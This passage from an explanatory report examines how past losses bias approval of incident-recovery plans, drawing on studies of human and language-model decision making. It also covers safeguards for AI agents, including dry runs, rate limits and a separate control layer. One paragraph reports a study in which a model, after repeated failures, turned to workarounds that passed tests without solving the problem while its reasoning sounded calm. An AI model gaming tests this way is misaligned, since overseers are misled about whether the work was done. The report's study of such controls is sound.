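Other experiments suggest that some human patterns grow stronger as models improve. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o when the possible outcomes were losses, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4. Prospect theory predicts this kind of risk-taking in people, but a player who maximized the average result would also have gambled in a quarter of those trials. Bini, Cong and colleagues report a similar trend across several model families in *Behavioral Economics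 of AI* (2026). More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Asking the models to decide rationally reduced the biases. Telling a model to maximize expected value also narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in Lee and colleagues' slot machine game.

Models can also hold on to losses when they trade. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents built on 14 different models trade for 20 rounds in simulated stock markets. The agents were more likely to sell shares that had risen above their purchase price and to hold shares that had fallen below it, even after the researchers accounted for the agents' own price forecasts. Investors have the same habit, which economists call the disposition effect.

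Some of this selling may have been sensible. Each agent began with four shares, which the researchers treated as bought at 14, their true value. An agent that had bought no more shares therefore showed a gain exactly when the market overpriced them, which is a good time to sell. Accounting for the forecasts removes some of this problem, but they extended at most ten rounds ahead.

### Why stories and histories disagree

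Models show little sunk cost bias in many written stories but often persist when they have a history of their own actions. One possible reason is that their training data includes discussion of the stories. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B a standard framing problem, which describes the same outcomes as either gains or losses. People usually gamble more when the outcomes are described as losses, but the model almost always took the sure option either way. When the prompt said that this was a framing experiment, the model took the sure option 99% of the time for gains but only 38% of the time for losses. The effect was even larger in an invented scenario, so the model was not just repeating memorized figures.

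A prompt about a real outage does not name a psychology experiment, so the unlabeled results are the better guide. They suggest that this model would propose the certain 55 units of plan A over the even bet of plan B, even if the prompt emphasized the 100 missing units. A model's bias could also be hidden when it recognizes a familiar problem. Many texts that describe the sunk cost fallacy also tell readers to ignore sunk costs, and a model may apply that advice to a tidy business story but not to a long log of failed commands.

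Choosing in a game also differs from answering a question about one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had models play a fishing game designed to study sunk costs. A player fills a net with one kind of animal and loses that progress by switching to another. The researchers measured how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay, a score that would be 0 for an ideal player.

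| Player | Average score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |

GPT-5 persisted more than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Persisting hurt GPT-5's results modestly, as it filled about two fewer nets than people. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more.

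People in Negrini, Riedl and Wibral's experiment showed the opposite pattern, with a sunk cost effect in the stories but not in the games. A model could therefore show no sunk cost effect in any test based on Staw's case or the airline story and still, when run as an agent, keep repairing the wrong fault.

The third reason is that a history changes the text from which the model generates its next step. A record of searches about an organizing committee makes another search about the committee more likely, just as a paragraph about one subject makes the next sentence likely to be about it too. This would explain why the content of Xiao and Yu's histories mattered but their stated owner did not. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports a possible mechanism, in which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones through a single direction in its internal activity that is the same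 across topics. Removing that direction left at most 14% of the influence and did little damage to most models' general ability. The study concerns series of judgments rather than repairs, so it is uncertain whether the same direction keeps an agent on a failing plan.

None of these experiments gave a model an outage, a loss of data and a choice between recovery plans. Such a test would be much cheaper than the equivalent with people, because researchers can give a model the same incident with and without the failed fixes in its record and run each version hundreds of times. They would also need many different incidents, since repeated runs of one incident would only show how the model handles that incident.

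Repeated failure may also make an agent more likely to cheat. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of patterns of activity inside one of its models that correspond to emotion words. IT Brief Australia reports that the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after repeated failures in a programming task and peaked when the model considered a workaround that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening this pattern made such cheating more common, and strengthening a "calm" pattern made it less common. The experiment does not show that the model feels anything.

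That is closer to a risky recovery plan than most of the sunk cost experiments are, because an agent that has failed several times may propose a shortcut that only appears to restore the service. According to The Decoder, the reasoning in some of these cases read as methodical and calm even while the "desperate" signal drove the cheating, so an approver who judged such a proposal by its tone would have no warning.

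## Procedures meant to keep past losses out of the approval

Organizations can limit the influence of a prior loss on approvals in two ways. They can change what a request shows or who receives it, to improve the approver's judgment. They can also rely less on that judgment by building systems that block the most dangerous plans, no matter who approves them.

One reason to help approvers is that people know things no rule anticipates. An engineer may know that a ledger is useless until it is complete, or that another copy of the data is in a storage room. Limiting the approver's influence works even if nobody knows which bias is affecting the decision. Losses might make approvers reckless, cautious or attached to a plan, and a rule against destroying the last copy of the data protects it in every case. The same rule covers an agent that proposes riskier plans after a failure.

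Nobody appears to have tested any way of improving judgment on recovery decisions. The experiments concern investments, sales, product launches, hiring and everyday choices.

### What the request shows

A request can list what may still happen under each option and leave out what has already happened. The request should always include a safe option. If plan B appears alone and the approver assumes that rejecting it means restoring nothing, the repair looks like an average gain of 50 units with nothing given up. Under the prospect theory parameters used earlier, plan B then scores higher than doing nothing, whether outcomes are counted from before the incident (−58.8 against −129.5) or from the damaged state (24.2 against 0). The approver can see that the repair gives up 5 units on average compared with plan A only if the request lists both plans.

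The option treated as safe needs its own list of possible results, because the usual choice, a rollback, may not be safe. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when engineers ship dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version can also remove security patches and bug fixes released since.

Companies often review an approved project before it is finished, which resembles the choice in a staged recovery plan. *Looking to the Past or to the Future*, by Demek, Thornock and colleagues, tested how the wording of such a review affects the decision. The participants were 297 accounting students who had agreed to fund a video game. Some later received a report that the game had earned less so far than forecast but would now earn more overall. The report gave figures for either the past shortfall or the improved forecast. The students could continue the project or sell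 the game to an outside buyer for about the return they had originally expected, which meant giving up about 8% of the potential return.

When the figures showed the past shortfall, 33.8% continued the project, compared with 63.5% when they showed the future return. A replication with 308 experienced workers gave similar results. The shortfall made people quit a good project, whereas the sunk cost studies suggest they would persist. Demek and colleagues think this happened because the buyer's offer let people close a losing account without a loss. If so, figures about past damage could push an approver toward whichever option seems likely to break even, which might be a rollback in one incident and plan B in another.

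Both groups read about the shortfall in words, so the comparison shows the effect of emphasis, not of leaving out the past. More than a third of the students still made the worse choice when the figures focused on the future. An approver will also know about the outage, whatever the request contains.

### Writing off the loss first

A team could record the missing data as lost before anyone considers the next plan, so that any data it restores afterwards counts as a gain. The idea comes from the realization effect, and nobody appears to have tried it as a workplace procedure. In the laboratory, typing a word to close an account had fragile effects, so a tick box in an incident tool may have little effect.

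Writing off the loss could also make an approver too cautious. A repair with a 0.7 chance of working would restore 70 units on average, 15 more than plan A. But prospect theory implies that an approver who counts from the damaged state would turn it down, because they would want a chance of at least 0.78. A team that writes off the loss should therefore also show the approver the average results.

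### Limits agreed in advance

With a stopping rule, a team decides before it starts when it will give up. Suppose the team has a spare copy, so a failed repair only loses time, and plan A will still restore 55 units afterwards. A successful repair would restore 45 more. With the repair tool from the earlier example, the chance of success falls from 1 in 4 on the first attempt to 1 in 6 on the second and 1 in 10 on the third. On average, the attempts add 11.25, 7.5 and 4.5 units. If the delay from each attempt is as bad as losing 6 units, the team should stop after two failed attempts and run plan A.

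Stopping rules seem to work better when someone other than the decision maker sets them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives tended to stick with failing product launches, and it tests five ways to reduce this. Executives who set their own stopping rules at launch still persisted, and better information did not help much either. The most effective aids were a rule set for the executives beforehand and a new decision maker. The weak result for self-set rules is consistent with the behavior of the brokerage customers who moved their own loss limits once they were losing. A team that wants a two-attempt limit should therefore put it in the software, where the approver on duty cannot change it.

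Budgets can also make people stop too early. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, argues that people set a mental budget for a type of expense and track their spending against it. In several demonstrations, including one with real money, people stopped investing when they should have continued. A team that has allowed six hours for plan A might abandon it at hour six, with one hour of copying left. A limit based on the remaining work and the current odds would avoid this, though it takes longer to write and is easier to dispute.

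### A different approver

In a 1987 *Harvard Business Review* article on escalation, Barry Staw and Jerry Ross advised managers to have somebody else make the later decisions about a project. They suggested making failure less threatening, for example by telling a competent manager that a choice that turned out badly had been sound at the time. They also recommended rewarding honest reporting as much as good results.

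*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested the effects of changing the decision maker and giving reassurance about the earlier choice. The participants were 123 employees of an engineering company who had managerial experience. They imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a sale, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20% chance of recovering all the money and an 80% chance of losing the full $100,000. Stopping would lose $60,000, while continuing would lose $80,000 on average.

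| Who had approved the spending | What participants heard about that decision | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | It showed poor judgment | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| The participant | It showed good judgment | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| A predecessor | It showed poor judgment | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| A predecessor | It showed good judgment | 11 of 28 (39%) |

Like plan B, this gamble has a worse average outcome than the safe option but could cancel the whole loss. Nearly half of the participants took it. Changing the decision maker made little difference overall, with 45% of successors and 50% of the original decision makers gambling. Reassurance backfired among the people responsible for the spending, and Barton and colleagues suggest that it made continuing seem less risky.

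The reassured participants read that stopping would "save" $40,000, while the others read that it meant accepting a loss of $60,000, so either the blame or the wording could have caused the difference. In addition, the participants only imagined having approved the spending. It is therefore too early to conclude that companies should blame their approvers.

A successor may share the original approver's attachment to the plan. In the first of three experiments in *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), 55 students took over from a financial executive who had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. They divided another $10 million between that division and a second one. Students who first imagined the executive's thoughts and feelings gave the failing division more than those told to stay objective. In another experiment, with 33 economics students, those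 who had just written about working with others gave more to a predecessor's failing division than those who had written about working alone, and they felt worse about themselves after seeing its results.

These experiments are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But engineers who share an on-call rota have much more in common than two strangers in a laboratory. A handover in which the outgoing engineer explains why each stage seemed right also encourages the newcomer to see the plan as that engineer does. An approver from another team would be more detached but would know less about the system.

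### Rewarding people who stop

Reassurance does not give people a reason to stop a failing project. In *Celebrating Failure*, Sabel, Gerstel and Wöhrmann tested awards that do, modeled on those some companies give for failed projects. Online participants chose between two investment projects, one of which was riskier but better on average. Those who chose the riskier one later learned that it was failing. They could expect to earn $2.66 if they continued and $3.00 if they moved the money elsewhere.

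In one experiment, some participants could win an award that celebrated ending a failing project, and others could win one that celebrated taking risks. Both awards came with 10 cents and required the winner to have stopped in time. Participants rated whether to continue from 0 (definitely stop) to 100 (definitely continue). The average rating was 62.7 with no award on offer, 44.0 with the award for stopping, and 53.2 with the award for risk-taking. The difference between the risk-taking award and no award was not statistically significant.

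Sabel and colleagues analyzed only the 165 people who had picked the riskier project. Either kind of award raised the share who picked it from about 47% to nearly three-quarters, so the groups being compared may have differed before the bad news arrived.

The extra boldness at the start did no harm in this experiment, because the risky project was the better choice. With recovery plans, however, an approver who knows that the company will praise a timely stop might approve more gambles like plan B, which cannot be stopped usefully once it starts. The award suits staged plans better, because the approver can still end the work before it does damage. The award would also offset some of the extra trust that Umphres found observers give to people who persist.

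### Advice from a language model

An approver could ask a language model for a second opinion. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral research to policy, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in August 2025 (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no help, and a second could consult a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. A third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering, and a fourth had to do the same with a version that asked questions instead of giving answers.

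In the sunk cost task, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and a library then offered a better room for free. Half had paid a nonrefundable $300. The others had paid a $30 deposit and would owe another $270 on the day. Without help, those who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel. The gap was 16 points among those who had to consult the chatbot that gave answers. The other two versions did not reduce it significantly.

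Reasonable behavior may explain some of the 29-point difference. People who had paid $300 could keep the hotel at no further cost, while those who had paid a deposit would have to pay another $270 to keep it. Someone who ignored sunk costs but disliked changing a booking could keep the room in the first case and give it up in the second. A cleaner test would make the remaining cost the same for both groups.

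Another task resembles what an approver faces after a failed fix. Participants imagined being a taxi driver who had chosen a route on which 11% of drivers arrive late over one on which 15% do. People without help were 32 percentage points more likely to switch to the worse route next time if the passenger had missed the flight than if the passenger had caught it. The gap was 10 points among those who had to consult the chatbot. A chatbot might similarly keep an approver from abandoning a sound plan because of one unlucky result. But its advice can also mislead, since the chatbot strengthened a different bias, in which adding an inferior option makes an expensive one look attractive.

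The improvement did not last. When BIT removed the chatbot and asked about a cinema ticket for a badly reviewed film, the groups did not differ in sensitivity to sunk costs, so an approver would need the advice at every approval. Dropout may also have biased the results, since 94% of those without help finished but only 70% of those who had to consult the answering chatbot did. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, dropout could account for some of the effects or even reverse them.

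BIT's chatbot was given a simple question in which one room was clearly better. A model that reads a long log of failed repairs may do worse. The reviewing model should therefore receive the options and their odds without the log, and it should be separate from the agent that wrote the plan. Google similarly isolates the AI that writes code from the AI that tests it. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) proposes a direct test of whether an AI adviser reduces escalation, but reports only the study design.

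### Limits on what anyone can run

Google's published safeguards mostly restrict actions, so they don't depend on improving anyone's judgment. They require every tool an agent may use to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's outcome and its *blast radius*, the extent of the damage it could do, before anything changes. This requirement would have helped in the DataTalks.Club incident.

Rate limits cap how often an agent can act, and circuit breakers cut it off when it gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. Engineers can also use an emergency "Red Button" to pause all agent actions under way and block new ones. During a series of failed repairs, a rate limit works as a stopping rule set by someone other than the approver, who cannot quietly extend it.

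Google's software scores the risk of each proposed action based on current conditions, including active incidents, software releases in progress and the time of day. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at night but dangerous at the regional peak. A past loss therefore affects the score only by changing what could still go wrong, as normative theory recommends. But requests with high scores go to a human approver, so the most dangerous requests during an incident reach someone whose judgment the loss may have affected.

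The strictest safeguard is a separate control layer between the agent and the systems it acts on. The agent submits a request, and the layer checks, for example, whether there is enough spare capacity and whether another action is already running. It applies the same checks to people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the underlying tools must be unable to take down Google's services on their own, whoever uses them. This protects against reckless requests from the agent and also against an approver who is determined to go ahead.

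One check confirms that the action relates to an open incident. A team that closed an incident to settle the loss would block its own next repair, so it should record the loss separately and leave the incident open.

Of the measures here, only Google's safeguards have a record of use in real recovery actions. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the published results concern speed, such as a 44% cut in the time needed to limit an incident's damage when engineers use AI-built dashboards. Google has not reported how many harmful actions the safeguards stopped, or compared similar incidents with and without them.

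### Plans A, B and C under both approaches

Suppose a company adds two rules to its control layer. The first forbids any action that might leave the missing data with no surviving copy. The second requires the team to take a *snapshot*, a copy of the live data, before any repair that changes that data.

| Plan | If the approver compares future results | If the control layer enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|
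| A, copy out 55 units | Accept, with the highest average at 55 | Runs, because 55 units end up in a new copy |
| B, even chance of all 100 | Reject, at 5 units below plan A | Blocked, because failure would leave no copy |
| C, 95% chance of 60, 5% chance of destroying 100 live units | Reject, at 3 units below plan A | Blocked until the team has a snapshot |

The snapshot can make plan C the best choice. If the team can restore the live data after a failure, the plan averages 0.95 × 60 = 57 units, 2 more than plan A. Comparing the plans as the agent wrote them would not have shown this. The advantage disappears if the delay from taking the snapshot loses more than 2 units.

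The rule against plan B is cruder because it also blocks a repair with a 0.9 chance of success, which would restore 90 units on average, 35 more than plan A. An approver who compared the average results would correctly approve that repair.

A short form can combine the first approach's measures. This example covers the agent's request to run plan B, using odds from an invented repair record.

| Field | Entry |
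|---|---|
| Proposed action | Repair the surviving copy in place |
| Safe alternative | Copy out the readable records |
| Possible results of the proposal | 50%: 100 units restored. 50%: none restored, copy destroyed |
| Possible results of the alternative | 55 units restored for certain |
| Average result | Proposal 50, alternative 55 |
| Source of the odds | The tool repaired 12 of 24 similar files |
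| Chance the proposal needs to match the alternative | 55% |
| Are partial results useful? | Yes, customers can use each record separately |
| Dry run | Changes the only copy, does not touch live systems |
| Can we undo it? | No |
| Cost of waiting | 2 units an hour, as the copy is deteriorating |
| Stopping rule | No further repair attempts on this copy |
| Approver's part in earlier stages | None |
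| Decision | Reject and run the alternative |

The approval form leaves out the hours already spent, the number of failed fixes and the name of whoever approved them. If a failed fix changed the odds, it should appear only in the line that gives the source of the odds.

That line also shows how uncertain the estimates can be. With 12 successes in 24 attempts, the true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, a range that includes the 55% the repair needs. The form cannot establish that plan A is better, but it gives the approver a reason to prefer the certain result when the estimates are this close. It also makes optimistic guesses easier to spot, because anyone who writes 60% has to state its source.

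### What the procedures cost

Every check takes time, and damage may grow in the meantime. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute, so spending three minutes on a form would have cost it about $30 million. For this reason, Google gives the agents that gather background on an alert only about two minutes. When damage is growing fast, the team should first stop the source if it can, then compare repairs.

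The acceptable delay should depend on the size of the possible mistake. Suppose bringing in a fresh approver takes half an hour, which loses 1 unit at the rate on the form, and reduces the chance of wrongly approving a gamble from 40% to 30%. Plan B is 5 units worse than plan A, so the handover saves only 0.5 units on average, less than the delay loses. Plan D, the gamble that could destroy another 200 units, is 225 units worse than plan A, so the same handover saves 22.5 units on average.

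A new approver also lacks context, and may not know that the repair tool has already failed on similar files or which customers need their records first. When AI Operator cannot find a cause, it posts its whole investigation so that an engineer doesn't have to start again. This solves much of the problem, but the new approver then receives the agent's theory of the fault along with the facts. Gunia and colleagues' results suggest handing over test results, odds and remaining steps, and leaving out the arguments for earlier approvals. No experiment has compared this kind of handover with a full one.

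Excess caution is harder to notice, because nobody investigates a good repair that an approver turned down. A company can reduce it by allowing exceptions to its hard rules, but exceptions bring back the judgment that the rules were meant to limit. As a compromise, an outside approver could lift the block on a repair only when its estimated average beats the safe option by a set margin. With a margin of 10 units, a repair like plan B would need an estimated chance of success of at least 65%. If prior spending inflates estimates by about 7 points, as it did among Arkes and Blumer's students, a repair that just qualifies has a true chance of about 58%, which still beats plan A by about 3 units. However, an approver with accurate estimates would have to refuse repairs with a chance between 55% and 65%, giving up as much as 10 units on average each time.
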